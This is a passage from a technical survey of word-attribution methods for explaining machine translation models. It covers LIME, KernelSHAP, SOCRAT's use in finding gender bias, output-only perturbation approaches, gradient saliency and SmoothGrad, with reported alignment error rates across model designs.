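where $z_j$ is 1 if word $j$ is present and 0 if it isn't, $f(z)$ is the model's prediction for that subset, and $\pi(z)$ is the subset's weight. LIME also limits the number of words with nonzero coefficients, to keep the explanation short.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to find a flaw in training data that a classifier's accuracy did not reveal. The classifier distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy, but the highest-scoring words in one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

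LIME's scores depend on how the versions of the sentence are weighted. Suppose the full German sentence has weight 1, the versions missing one cue have weight 0.5 each, and the version missing both has weight 0.1. The best-fitting linear model then gives "Park" and "Holz" 0.17 each. If all four versions had equal weight, each cue would get 0.40. If the version missing both cues had almost no weight, the scores would approach 0.02, the same as when each cue is removed alone. No linear model can fit all four probabilities, so the weights determine where it fits badly. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that when a model is highly non-linear even close to the original input, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

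Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights make the regression return Shapley values. For a subset with $s$ of the $n$ words present, the weight is

$$\pi(z) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\, s\,(n-s)}$$

The weight is infinite for the full and the empty sentence, which forces the linear model to match the prediction exactly in both cases. Among the other subsets, those with almost all or almost none of the words count most. This method is KernelSHAP, and it gives each cue 0.40. In Lundberg and Lee's experiments on decision trees, it reached a given accuracy with fewer model runs than sampling orders did. (Averaging gradients over random noise also has a close link to this kind of local regression.)

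Implementations also differ in how they remove words. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) analyses a version of LIME that replaces every occurrence of a chosen word with an unknown-word token. In a German sentence with three instances of "der", all three would share one score, although each might account for a different part of the translation.

Both methods can fill an attribution map if the researcher uses the probability of one target word at a time as the prediction. *Machine Translation Explanations*, a demonstration for the SHAP software library, does this for open English–Spanish and English–French models. Nourbakhsh and colleagues included GradientSHAP, which approximates Shapley values using gradients, in their 2026 comparison of eight methods. In one French–English experiment, they tried four ways of feeding the maps into a second model, and GradientSHAP's maps helped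 least in all four. They raised the translation score by 1.5 to 7.1 points, compared with 12.9 to 29.1 for attention. This poor result applies to the gradient approximation and doesn't show how well sampled Shapley values would have done.

### Attribution from output text alone

Every score described so far requires the probability of a chosen target word, but a commercial translation service may return only a translation. *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2017) introduces SOCRAT, a method for this situation. It translates many variants of the source sentence and checks which words of the original translation still appear.

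SOCRAT generates the variants with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress sentences into vectors and reconstruct the sentences from them. The encoder maps each input sentence to a range of vectors. SOCRAT draws random vectors from this range, and the decoder turns each into a sentence. Training encourages nearby vectors to produce sentences with similar meanings, so the variants should resemble the original. A setting controls how widely SOCRAT samples. For English input, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola trained the autoencoder on 10 million sentences of the kind used to train the translation systems.

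The translation system then translates every variant, and SOCRAT reduces each pair to a record of presence and absence. For the German example, a variant such as "Die Bank in Berlin ist alt" might produce "The bank in Berlin is old". "Park", "Holz" and "bench" are all absent from this pair. For each word $y_j$ of the original translation, a logistic regression estimates the probability that it appears in the translation $\tilde{y}$ of a variant $\tilde{x}$:

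$$P(y_j \in \tilde{y} \mid \tilde{x}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\sum_i \theta_{ij}\,\phi_i(\tilde{x})\big)}$$

Here $\phi_i(\tilde{x})$ is 1 if the variant still contains the original source word $x_i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient $\theta_{ij}$ is the attribution score for source word $i$ and target word $j$. The regression includes all source words at once, which helps to separate the effects of words that often disappear together. It is also Bayesian, so it starts from a prior guess about the coefficients and returns a range of uncertainty for each. A source word that changed in only a few variants gets a wide range.

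The result is an attribution map, which SOCRAT treats as a network of weighted links between source and target words. SOCRAT's last step cuts the network into groups to minimize the total weight of the links between them. The cut accounts for the uncertainty ranges so that it doesn't depend too heavily on coefficients that might be wrong. A group with only weak links to the rest, such as a noun phrase and its translation, ranks as the most relevant part of the explanation.

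Like LIME, SOCRAT fits a simple model to the results of many changes. However, its inputs are meant to be whole sentences rather than sentences with missing words, and its outcome is whether a word appears rather than a probability. Neither method detects redundant cues automatically. The regression can identify "Park" and "Holz" as relevant only if some of the variants lack both.

### Tests on pronunciations and translations

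Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first tested SOCRAT on a system whose correct attributions they knew, a dictionary of about 130,000 English words and their pronunciations. The dictionary maps "vowels", for example, to the symbols V AW1 AH0 L Z. SOCRAT had to infer which letters produced which sounds, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared its answers with 100 entries they had labelled by hand. SOCRAT's AER was only about ten points higher than that of a statistical aligner trained on the full dictionary.

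That is a good result for a method that uses only one word and its neighbours. However, the experiment tested only part of SOCRAT, because the variants were real dictionary words within two edits of the original and the autoencoder wasn't used. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola didn't report an AER for translation, where the variants are much less reliable.

The SOCRAT paper compares three English-to-German translators: Microsoft's Azure service, a small neural model and a native German speaker. Each translated 100 variants of every sentence. For "Students said they looked forward to his class", the three translations differed, but SOCRAT found mostly the same two groups of words in each. The group containing the subject always ranked first.

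The links were stronger for the human than for the two machines. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that the human was more consistent because people remember earlier sentences, whereas the machines translate each sentence separately. Another possible explanation is that the human was told to translate word for word, as far as possible, whenever a variant had no direct translation, which would tie each German word more closely to one English word.

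For the neural model, SOCRAT's groups could also be compared with attention weights. In the sentence shown, the two broadly agreed, and SOCRAT linked an unknown-word token in the output to the source word "appeals". This comparison provides only weak support because it relies on individual examples and attention weights are themselves an unreliable measure.

They also examined a deliberately mediocre dialogue system, which answered "What do you mean it doesn't matter?" with a sensible-looking "I don't know". Using SOCRAT, they found that the answer depended almost entirely on "What" and "you". The system had probably memorized a connection between question words and stock replies.

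### What SOCRAT revealed about bias

In the most convincing translation test, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola deliberately biased the training data. From an English–French corpus, they took about 6,000 sentence pairs in which the French used informal forms such as "tu" (you), and added "However" to the start of the English sentences. They then trained a translation model on these pairs and a million others without "however" on the English side. The model translated "However, you might think this is good" with a sentence beginning "Tu peux penser" (you may think).

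SOCRAT found strong links from "However" to "tu" and "peux". When the researchers removed only "However" from the sentence, the model switched to the formal register, which confirmed that the influence was real. Because this bias depended on one word, removing each word in turn would also have found it. SOCRAT's advantage should be larger when several words have the same effect, but this experiment didn't test that.

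They then looked for biases in Azure's English-to-French translations, using English sentences that did not specify gender. Azure tended to use masculine forms for doctors, professors and people described as smart or talented, and feminine forms for dancers, nurses and people described as charming or compassionate. SOCRAT linked "charming" strongly to "danseuse" (female dancer) and "doctor" to "ce" (masculine "this"). In a plural sentence whose French translation required no choice of gender, links between different parts of the sentence were much weaker.

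The link from "charming" to "danseuse" suggests gender bias more strongly than the link from "doctor" to "ce". French grammar makes "ce" agree with the noun "médecin" (doctor), so any method should find some connection between "doctor" and "ce". But no grammatical rule makes the dancer's gender depend on "charming". The evidence is a few sentences from a 2017 service, enough to show how such a bias might arise but not how common it was. Later studies of gender in translation address the question more directly by attributing the model's preference for one form over the other.

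### Variants that drift

SOCRAT needs variants close to the original sentence, but the autoencoder often fails to produce them. The published variants of "Students said they looked forward to his class" begin with small changes, such as "history" for "class". Variants from more distant random vectors include "Producers said they looked forward to his cities" and "What having they: visit to his language?" The translator is then translating nonsense, much as it might be when words are deleted.

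Small changes cause problems too. The regression records only which original words remain, so it treats replacing "class" with "history" as removing "class" and ignores any effect of "history". The autoencoder also changes related words together. In the 15 variants printed for this sentence, "forward" never appears without "looked", which makes it hard to separate their effects.

Large language models can now write better variants. *LIME-LLM* (2026) first chooses which words to change, then asks a language model to fill the gaps, generating one fluent text for each choice. This avoids broken text and still records which words changed, which a linear model like LIME's needs. In its experiments on classifiers, the explanations were more stable and plausible than those from random deletion or unrestricted rewriting. The same procedure would suit translation, though fluent replacements still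 introduce new meanings.

### Rephrased translations and random variation

A different weakness of the record of presence and absence is that it counts a paraphrase as a loss. A system might translate "class" as "Unterricht" in the original sentence and as "Kurs" in a variant where only "Students" has changed. "Unterricht" then counts as absent, and the regression partly attributes it to "Students". The record also can't distinguish two occurrences of the same target word, because it shows only whether the word appears somewhere in the translation.

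More recent methods compare whole outputs instead. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, remove parts of the input, have the model generate a new output, and measure its similarity to the original output. They tried several similarity measures, most of which use a second language model to compare meanings. On summarization and question answering, some of these text-only measures produced scores that closely resembled those computed from the model's own probabilities. This is encouraging for closed systems, but nobody has shown that it holds for translation.

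Attribution scores depend on how the similarity between outputs is measured. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) applies TokenSHAP to programming prompts. TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values by omitting different combinations of tokens and comparing the model's responses. It represents each response by its word frequencies, giving more weight to rare words, so a paraphrase still counts as a change.

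Comparing whole outputs also gives each source word only one score for the entire translation, but a researcher who wants to know what produced "bench" needs a separate score for each target word. One solution is to align every new translation with the original translation and see what has replaced each word. *Perturbation-based QE* (2023) does this to find unreliable words in the output of closed translation systems.

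Large language models add another difficulty because they can produce different outputs for the same input. In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) therefore replace a token with its closest neighbours in meaning and generate many outputs for the original prompt and each changed prompt. They then measure how much the outputs for the two prompts differ, compared with how much repeated outputs for the original differ from each other. A token gets a high score only if changing it affects the outputs more than chance does.

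Even a reliable effect may not be specific to the word that was changed. *Compared to What?* (2026) tested language models on 919 medical case descriptions. Changing the patient's gender altered the answer about 15% of the time, but harmless rewordings altered it about as often. SOCRAT's uncertainty ranges reflect the limited number of variants, but they do not compare a word's effect with that of harmless rewordings. A study of "charming" and "danseuse" would be stronger if it also reported how changing an irrelevant word affects the translation.

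### The number of queries

Output-only methods need a new translation for every variant, whereas forced decoding only has to score an existing one. For a 20-word sentence, SOCRAT's 100 variants provide only five observations per coefficient. LIME by default uses thousands of samples regardless of text length, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues consider prohibitive for large language models. Their version uses a fixed number of samples per input unit. With ten samples per word, for example, a 20-word sentence would need 200 translations. Their version also changes only a few units at a time, which keeps the inputs closer to the original.

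They also tried a form of Shapley values that needs less computation because it removes only words near the one being scored. In translation, this can miss the combined effect of related cues that are far apart. If "Park" and "Holz" stood at opposite ends of a long sentence, the method would never remove both at once, and each would again score about 0.02.

Using a stand-in for the closed system also saves queries. In *RoPE-LIME*, Picov and Goru (2026) take one fixed output from a closed model and let a smaller open model compute its probability as the input changes. This greatly reduces the number of queries and avoids comparing regenerated texts. SHAP offers a similar option for systems that return only text. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes a stand-in trained for the purpose, which then needs no further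 queries. But it scores whole sentences of the prompt, so it cannot score the individual words of a source sentence.

Scores computed on any stand-in model describe that model and may not apply to the closed system. For example, an open model might assign "bench" a high probability because of "Park", while the closed system relied on "Holz". Both would produce the same translation, so the output would not reveal the difference. To check whether the scores apply to the closed system, a researcher can remove the highest-scoring words from the source and send it the result. This takes a few extra queries.

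No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used output-only attribution on a commercial translator or on a large language model that translates. Recent work has focused on question answering, summarization, programming and legal prompts. Nourbakhsh and colleagues studied translation, but with open models whose internal values they could read. The few Azure examples from 2017 are therefore still the best-documented use of the approach on a commercial translation service.

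## Gradient saliency and averaging over noise

A researcher with access to a translation model's internals can estimate a source word's influence on a target word without removing any words, by computing the gradient of the target word's probability with respect to the source word's embedding. This gradient shows how fast the probability would change if the embedding changed slightly. Developers train neural networks using gradients, so the software that runs a model can already compute them.

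Gradient saliency came from image classification. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used gradients to highlight the areas of an image that distinguished its class from others. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) applied the method to words, and Ding and colleagues used it in 2019 to align words in translation. Papers often call the resulting scores saliency.

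### From a slope to a forecast

Let $e_j$ be the embedding of source word $j$ and $g_j$ the gradient of the target word's probability $P$ with respect to it. The gradient is a vector as long as the embedding. Each of its entries gives the rate at which $P$ rises as the corresponding number in the embedding rises. If every embedding changes by a small amount $\delta_j$, the first-order Taylor expansion of the new probability is

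$$P(e + \delta) \approx P(e) + \sum_j g_j \cdot \delta_j$$

This replaces the network with a linear function that has the same value and slope at the current input. The approximation is good for very small changes and can be poor for large ones. Ding and colleagues explicitly say that the method assumes a word that matters for small changes also matters in general.

The expansion connects gradients with word removal. Replacing word $j$ with a zero embedding is a change of $\delta_j = -e_j$, so the predicted fall in probability is $g_j \cdot e_j$. Some papers call this product of gradient and embedding weighted gradient or Input × Gradient. It is a linear estimate of the prediction difference, computed without removing the word.

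### One number per word

An attribution map needs a single score for each source word, but an embedding may have 512 numbers, which gives each word 512 slopes. Li, Chen and colleagues average the absolute values of the slopes. *Jacobian Scopes* uses the Euclidean length of the gradient and proves that this length measures the largest effect a small change of fixed size could have in any direction. Both scores are gradient norms, so they measure the gradient's size and have no sign.

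Ding and colleagues argue for gradient times embedding instead, by treating the lookup of a word's embedding as a multiplication. Let $W$ be the table of embeddings, with one row for each vocabulary entry, and let $z$ be a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the entry for the source word and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the two picks out the word's row, $e_j = W^\top z$. By the chain rule, the slope with respect to entry $k$ of $z$ is

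$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial z_k} = g_j \cdot W_k$$

For the entry of the actual source word, $W_k$ is $e_j$, so the slope is $g_j \cdot e_j$. Ding and colleagues discard the slopes for all the other entries. A zero in $z$ only means that the source word is not the word for that entry, whereas a black pixel can be part of what an image shows.

The two scores can differ greatly. In this invented example, the embeddings have only two numbers:

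| Source word | Embedding | Gradient | Gradient norm (length) | Gradient times embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (2, −1) | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.32 | 0.5 |
| Second | (1, 2) | (−0.3, −0.1) | 0.32 | −0.5 |
| Third | (1, −3) | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.32 | 0 |

The gradient norm gives the three words the same score. Gradient times embedding indicates that the first word supports the target word, the second opposes it, and shrinking the third word's embedding would have no immediate effect. The model is still sensitive to the third word, since moving its embedding in another direction would change the probability.

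*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) discusses the same choice for images. Multiplying the gradient by the input makes sense for a linear model, where a weight times its input is that input's contribution to the output. But if black is stored as 0, a map made this way can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

If "der" appears three times in a source sentence, the software normally looks up the same row of $W$ each time and merges the three gradients, so each occurrence needs its own copy of the embedding to get a separate score.

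### What the sign adds

Ding and colleagues show why the sign matters with the German word "nur" (only), which the human translation of their example sentence leaves out. The gradient norm gives "nur" a high score for several English words, including "should". Gradient times embedding gives it a large negative score for "should", meaning that "nur" made this word less likely. Annotators link words that translate each other, so a source word that makes a target word less likely should not be linked to it.

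The sign also helps separate competing translations. In the earlier example, "sitzt" (sits) made "bench" more likely and "bank" less likely. If these were the only two possible next words, their probabilities would add up to 1, so their gradients would be exact opposites. The gradient norm would then give "sitzt" the same score for both words, as attention weights do, while gradient times embedding would give it opposite scores.

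For word alignment, a negative score is a reason not to link two words, and Ding and colleagues set negative scores to zero in their maps. Someone investigating why a model nearly chose a different word would want to keep those scores. A score without a sign can't show whether a suspicious source word caused an error or made it less likely, though Ding and colleagues consider such scores sufficient for error analysis.

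### The cost of a map

One backward pass gives the gradients for every source word, but for only one target word. For a 20-word sentence with a 20-word translation, a full map therefore takes one forward run and 20 backward passes. Removing each source word in turn takes 21 forward runs, each of which scores the whole translation, so gradients save little computation on a full map. They save much more when a researcher wants to explain a single target word, which takes one backward pass instead of 20 extra forward runs.

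A backward pass can also be fast. In one example from *Jacobian Scopes*, it took 0.027 seconds on a single graphics card, compared with 0.069 seconds for the forward pass. The software saves time by computing gradients only for the input embeddings, not for the model's parameters.

### Noise and saturation

Gradients describe only the immediate surroundings of the input, which can mislead in two ways.

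First, the gradient can fluctuate rapidly while the function hardly does. For example, $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(200x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, but its gradient is 1.97 at $x = 1$ and −0.96 at $x = 1.02$. Changing $x$ from 1 to 0 lowers $f$ by 0.99, so $x$ clearly contributes positively, but the sign of the gradient depends on tiny differences in the input.

Smilkov and colleagues found similar fluctuations in an image classifier. They plotted the gradient for one pixel along a path between two images that people could not tell apart. The classifier labelled every image on the path correctly, yet the gradient changed considerably. According to *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025), earlier work found that this noise increases with network depth.

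The second problem is saturation, where an input has already had its full effect and a little more or less of it changes almost nothing. An example is

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10x}}$$

At $x = 1$, the function has a value of 0.99995 and a gradient of 0.00045. Multiplying the gradient by the input also gives 0.00045, which suggests that $x$ is irrelevant. But removing the input by setting $x$ to 0 lowers the function by 0.50, to 0.5, which is about 1,100 times the change predicted by this linear estimate.

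Saturation in the final step of a translation model harms alignment less than this suggests. When a target word's probability is close to 1, the final step shrinks the gradients for all source words by roughly the same factor, so their order can survive. Computing the gradient before that step avoids the problem. In the example, the log-odds are $10x$, with a gradient of 10 everywhere. Saturation deeper in the network is more serious because it can affect some source words and not others. In "Die Bank im Park ist aus Holz", either "Park" or "Holz" was enough to indicate a bench, so small changes to one may have little effect on the model's output while the other is present.

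Li, Chen and colleagues report a case where the gradient norm was misleading. A simple recurrent network correctly classified "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative, but the gradient norm assigned importance only to the second clause. The network confidently classified "though the plot is interesting" as positive when given that clause alone, so it must have used the first clause to classify the full sentence. They conclude that first derivatives may be too rough an approximation for highly non-linear models.

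### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues proposed averaging the gradient over many slightly altered copies of the input. In a translation model, their method, SmoothGrad, works as follows:

1. Add a small random number to every entry of every source embedding, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Run the model on the noisy embeddings, keeping the target prefix fixed, and compute the gradient of the target word's probability.
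3. Turn the gradient into one score per source word.
4. Repeat with fresh noise and average the scores.

With $n$ noisy copies and $\epsilon_i$ for the noise in copy $i$, the averaged gradient is

$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla P(e + \epsilon_i)$$

Ding and colleagues used $\sigma = 0.15$ and 30 copies. They added the noise to the embeddings because adding it to the one-hot vectors would have allowed less randomness for each word. For a 20-word translation, 30 copies require 30 forward and 600 backward passes, so the averaging adds a lot of computation.

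For images, Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and they saw little change beyond 50 noisy copies. They judged the maps by eye because they had no correct answer to compare them with. They acknowledge that the scattered pixels in an unsmoothed map might accurately reflect how the network classifies images, so a cleaner map, though more plausible, isn't necessarily more faithful.

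Averaging works well on the first kind of failure. For the function with the sine wave, noise of 0.15 spreads the copies over many waves, so the average gradient is 1, the slope of the overall trend. With 30 copies, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.26. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so halving the error takes four times as many copies.

The order of steps 3 and 4 matters for the gradient norm because positive and negative slopes cancel in an average, but their absolute values do not. In the same example, the average absolute slope is 1.44 however many copies the researcher uses.

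Ding and colleagues hoped that SmoothGrad would also help with saturation. In the saturated example, the effect depends heavily on the amount of noise:

| Noise $\sigma$ | Average gradient at $x = 1$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00045 |
| 0.15 | 0.0014 |
| 0.3 | 0.021 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.24 |

Averaging over noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 triples the gradient, but leaves it hundreds of times smaller than the effect of removal. The function is steep only near $x = 0$, more than six standard deviations away, so few noisy copies fall near it. Even when the standard deviation is as large as the input, the averaged gradient is only about half of the 0.50 effect of removal. Integrated gradients deals with saturation more directly by averaging gradients along a path from a reference input.

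### Blurring and regression

SmoothGrad has an exact interpretation. The average slope over noisy inputs equals the slope of the average output,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x + \epsilon)\big] = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}\big[f(x + \epsilon)\big]$$

so with enough copies, SmoothGrad gives the ordinary gradient of a blurred version of the model. The blur removes fluctuations much narrower than $\sigma$ and leaves broader trends in place. A SmoothGrad map therefore describes the model's typical behaviour around a sentence, and $\sigma$ determines how large an area that covers.

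Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove that the same average is also the result of a regression. Suppose a researcher adds normal noise to the input many times, records only the model's outputs, and fits a straight line to them. For a single input number, the slope of the line is the covariance between noise and output, divided by the variance of the noise. Let $\varphi$ be the density of the noise. Its derivative is $\varphi'(\epsilon) = -\epsilon\,\varphi(\epsilon)/\sigma^2$, so integration by parts gives

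$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\epsilon f(x+\epsilon)]}{\sigma^2} = -\int \varphi'(\epsilon)\, f(x+\epsilon)\, d\epsilon = \int \varphi(\epsilon)\, f'(x+\epsilon)\, d\epsilon = \mathbb{E}[f'(x+\epsilon)]$$

The left side is the slope of the regression line, and the right side is SmoothGrad. The theorem covers any number of inputs and any normal noise.

The regression is a variant of LIME that adds noise instead of removing words, weights all copies equally and doesn't limit the number of nonzero coefficients. SmoothGrad also changes all source words at once and finds the linear model that best fits the outcome, so gradient and perturbation methods are less distinct than they appear.

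Using gradients makes the calculation far more efficient. A 20-word sentence with 512 numbers per embedding has 10,240 inputs, so an ordinary regression needs more than 10,000 runs to determine all the coefficients. Each SmoothGrad copy gives a slope for every input. Agarwal and colleagues' bound on the number of copies SmoothGrad needs grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, while their bound for the regression grows slightly faster than the number of inputs. In experiments on online shopping and financial data, both methods needed far fewer copies than the bounds suggest, and SmoothGrad needed fewer than the regression.

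They also prove that the smoothed gradient can't change abruptly between nearby inputs. Its rate of change is at most the model's steepest gradient divided by $2\sigma$, so more noise guarantees more stable scores. However, a stable score may still be wrong, as the saturated example shows.

Adding noise to embeddings raises the same doubts about unnatural inputs as removing words, since almost none of the noisy embeddings belongs to a real word. *AdaptGrad* (2024) describes a similar problem with images, where SmoothGrad pushes some pixels outside the range of possible values. The paper attributes up to 12.62% of the noise remaining in the saliency maps to this problem.

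### Results on three kinds of translation model

Ding and colleagues tested both scores on three designs: a convolutional network, which processes a sentence through overlapping windows of words; an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one word after another; and a Transformer. They trained the German–English models on 1.9 million sentence pairs and compared the highest-scoring source words with human alignments of 508 pairs, using forced decoding. The AERs for German to English were:

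| Method | Convolutional | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 38.5 | 42.8 | 53.4 |
| Attention, averaged over noise | 40.2 | 47.3 | 55.8 |
| Gradient norm | 39.0 | 41.0 | 51.1 |
| Gradient norm with SmoothGrad | 40.7 | 39.4 | 36.4 |
| Gradient times embedding | 33.1 | 47.5 | 77.7 |
| Gradient times embedding with SmoothGrad | 27.3 | 31.4 | 36.4 |

For comparison, fast-align scored 28.4 and Giza++ 21.0. The gradient norm here is the version of Li, Chen and colleagues, the average absolute slope.

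Without smoothing, gradient times embedding aligns words very poorly with the Transformer. Its AER of 77.7 for German to English is far above the 52.95 that simple co-occurrence statistics achieved in the 2019 study of prediction difference. In all six translation directions that Ding and colleagues tested, between English and German, French or Romanian, its AER was 20 to 24 points worse than that of attention.

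SmoothGrad then lowered the Transformer's error rates by 33 to 47 points, to between 25.9 and 43.0. Averaging over noise might improve any map, so Ding and colleagues also averaged the attention weights over noisy inputs. This made the LSTM's attention worse in every direction and never helped the convolutional model. The Transformer's attention improved in three directions, by at most 5.6 points, and got worse in three. Averaging over noise therefore doesn't by itself explain the drop in the Transformer's error rates. The plain gradients were evidently fluctuating around a useful average, much as in the sine wave example.

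The results also hold for the model's own translations. Ding and colleagues aligned these translations with their sources automatically, counting links as sure when alignments in both directions agreed. For German to English, the Transformer's AER was 50.2 with attention, 76.7 with gradient times embedding and 26.6 with SmoothGrad added. Prediction difference did much better on a model's own output than on reference translations, but the plain gradient did not, so improbable target words can't explain the plain gradient's failure.

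The table overstates SmoothGrad's advantage over attention, because Ding and colleagues read the Transformer's attention from its final layer. Attention from the penultimate layer of Chen and colleagues' German-to-English Transformer had an AER of 33.3, or 20.9 when they read the weights one step later, both better than SmoothGrad's 36.4. SmoothGrad does not require choosing a layer, but attention from a well-chosen layer can align words at least as accurately with much less computation.

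SmoothGrad did best on the convolutional model. In three of six directions, gradient times embedding with SmoothGrad had a lower AER than fast-align, by 1.1 to 1.4 points. With both directions merged, it beat fast-align in all three language pairs. This is good evidence that the convolutional models had learned which words translate each other, since Ding and colleagues added no alignment component and changed no parameters.

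Error rates were generally lowest for convolutional models and highest for Transformers, although Ding and colleagues believe that their Transformers produced better translations than the LSTMs. They could not tell how much of the error came from the model, the attribution method or ambiguity in the human alignments, so the higher rates don't necessarily mean that Transformers capture word correspondences less well. They suggest that researchers comparing attribution methods might prefer a task with clearer answers, such as making a verb agree with its subject.

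### The choice of noise level

The amount of noise matters for Transformers. In one German–English sentence, the source word "wir" (we) scored very low for the output word "we" without noise, but scored highest of all the source words at $\sigma = 0.15$. Less noise did not reveal the wider trend, and at $\sigma = 0.3$ the alignment was almost random.

More noise also spreads the scores more evenly over the source sentence. Ding and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is low when a few words have most of the total score and high when all words have similar scores. For the German–English Transformer it was 1.91 without noise, 2.63 at $\sigma = 0.05$, 2.76 at 0.15 and 2.85 at 0.3. The setting that aligned words well produced scores almost as evenly spread as the setting that aligned them nearly at random. AER does not measure this, but a reader of the full map should not give much weight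 to small differences in score.

Ding and colleagues had no separate set of aligned sentences for choosing the settings, so they tuned the noise level and number of copies on 30 of the German–English test sentences, using the Transformer. They left these sentences in the test set and marked the affected results, including the 36.4. The tuning probably had little influence on the main result, because the 30 sentences are only 6% of the test set and the same settings produced similar improvements for the French and Romanian Transformers without further tuning.

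A noise level of 0.15 is less certain to suit other models. For images, it is a share of a known range of pixel values, but embeddings have no fixed range, so the same number can disturb one model a lot and another only a little. Ding and Koehn's later *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) sets the noise relative to the size of the embedding matrix.

### Whether Transformers need the sign

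Ding and colleagues attribute their score's success to its sign. Their results support this for two of the three designs, the convolutional and LSTM models. With SmoothGrad, gradient times embedding had an AER 5.0 to 13.4 points lower than the gradient norm in every translation direction for these models.

For Transformers, the advantage disappears. The two scores tie at 36.4 for German to English. Over the six directions, gradient times embedding does better in two and the gradient norm in three, with averages of 36.3 and 36.0. When the scores are computed on the models' own translations, gradient times embedding leads in four of the six, but its average is only about half a point lower. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient norm sometimes does better, but still conclude that their score is superior overall. Their results don't support that conclusion for Transformers, the design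 that most translation systems now use.

The sign matters more when cues compete. Ding and Koehn tested language models on sentence openings such as "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe", where the next word is "are". The plural "companies" supports "are", while the singular names "U.S." and "Europe" favour "is". An attribution passes the test if the highest-scoring noun has the correct number. When the model chooses the wrong verb, the highest-scoring noun should have the wrong number instead.

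They ran four such tests of number or gender on a Transformer with 16 layers. The table shows the share of cases that each score passed:

| Score | News sentences, number | Constructed sentences, number | Documents, gender | Constructed sentences, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.604 | 0.671 | 0.507 | 0.481 |
| Gradient norm with SmoothGrad | 0.592 | 0.654 | 0.529 | 0.437 |
| Gradient times embedding | 0.551 | 0.723 | 0.674 | 0.781 |
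| Gradient times embedding with SmoothGrad | 0.842 | 0.895 | 0.956 | 0.994 |

SmoothGrad greatly improves gradient times embedding but barely improves the gradient norm. Ding and Koehn present this as confirmation of the 2019 findings, but in 2019 SmoothGrad lowered the gradient norm's AER on the German–English Transformer from 51.1 to 36.4. The difference between the tasks is a likelier explanation. When the model chooses between "is" and "are", a singular noun can strongly favour the wrong one, and its gradient norm is still large. In word alignment, the source word with the largest influence on a target word is more often the one it translates, so ignoring the sign does less harm.

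The test was designed to reward signed scores, and it measures plausibility. Good results on it do not guarantee faithfulness, which Ding and Koehn tested separately. But the test is closer than word alignment to some of the questions people ask about translation, such as why a model chose a masculine form over a feminine one.

### Why plain gradients do so badly in Transformers

Ding and colleagues suspect that Transformers are strongly non-linear almost everywhere, so that a local slope is nearly always a poor guide. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) identify two specific causes. They start from the principle that all input scores should add up to the model's output, and check whether gradient times input preserves this total as it passes backwards through each part of the network.

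The total nearly vanishes in layer normalization, a step that rescales a vector so that its entries have a fixed spread. Multiplying the vector by 1.1 before this step hardly changes the result, because the rescaling cancels it. Gradient times input measures the effect of exactly this kind of stretching. With $V$ for the variance of the vector's entries and $\varepsilon$ for a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, Ali and colleagues show that

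$$\text{total before the step} = \left(1 - \frac{V}{\varepsilon + V}\right) \times \text{total after the step}$$

If $V$ is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.00001, only 0.001% of the total remains. The individual scores can still be large, but the positive and negative ones must almost cancel, so a word can get a large negative score without opposing the prediction. Attention heads also change the total, because each word affects both the vectors that attention combines and their weights.

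Ali and colleagues' remedy treats the rescaling factors and attention weights as constants when computing the gradient. It requires a few small changes to the code, but no noise or extra runs. They tested it by starting from a text of unknown-word tokens and restoring the original words in order of their scores. Better scores should raise the probability of the correct class sooner. On one set of film reviews, this probability, averaged over the restoration, was 0.908 with the remedy, 0.847 with plain gradient times input, and 0.664 with a random order.

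These results don't fully explain the failure in translation. On the same reviews, last-layer attention reached 0.712, so plain gradient times input clearly beat attention, whereas Ding and colleagues found the opposite. Ali and colleagues tested text classifiers and models for images and molecules, but not translation models. Their remedy changes how gradients pass backwards through the network, while SmoothGrad keeps the usual backward pass and averages the gradients over noisy copies of the input. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) treats these two approaches as the main ways to reduce gradient noise.

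### Newer translation models

Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found that maps from the two gradient scores were about equally useful to a second model, and less useful than maps from attention or value zeroing. Their comparison doesn't test whether the sign is useful, because both scores were vector lengths, which are never negative. For Input × Gradient, they multiplied each slope by the corresponding number in the embedding before computing the length.

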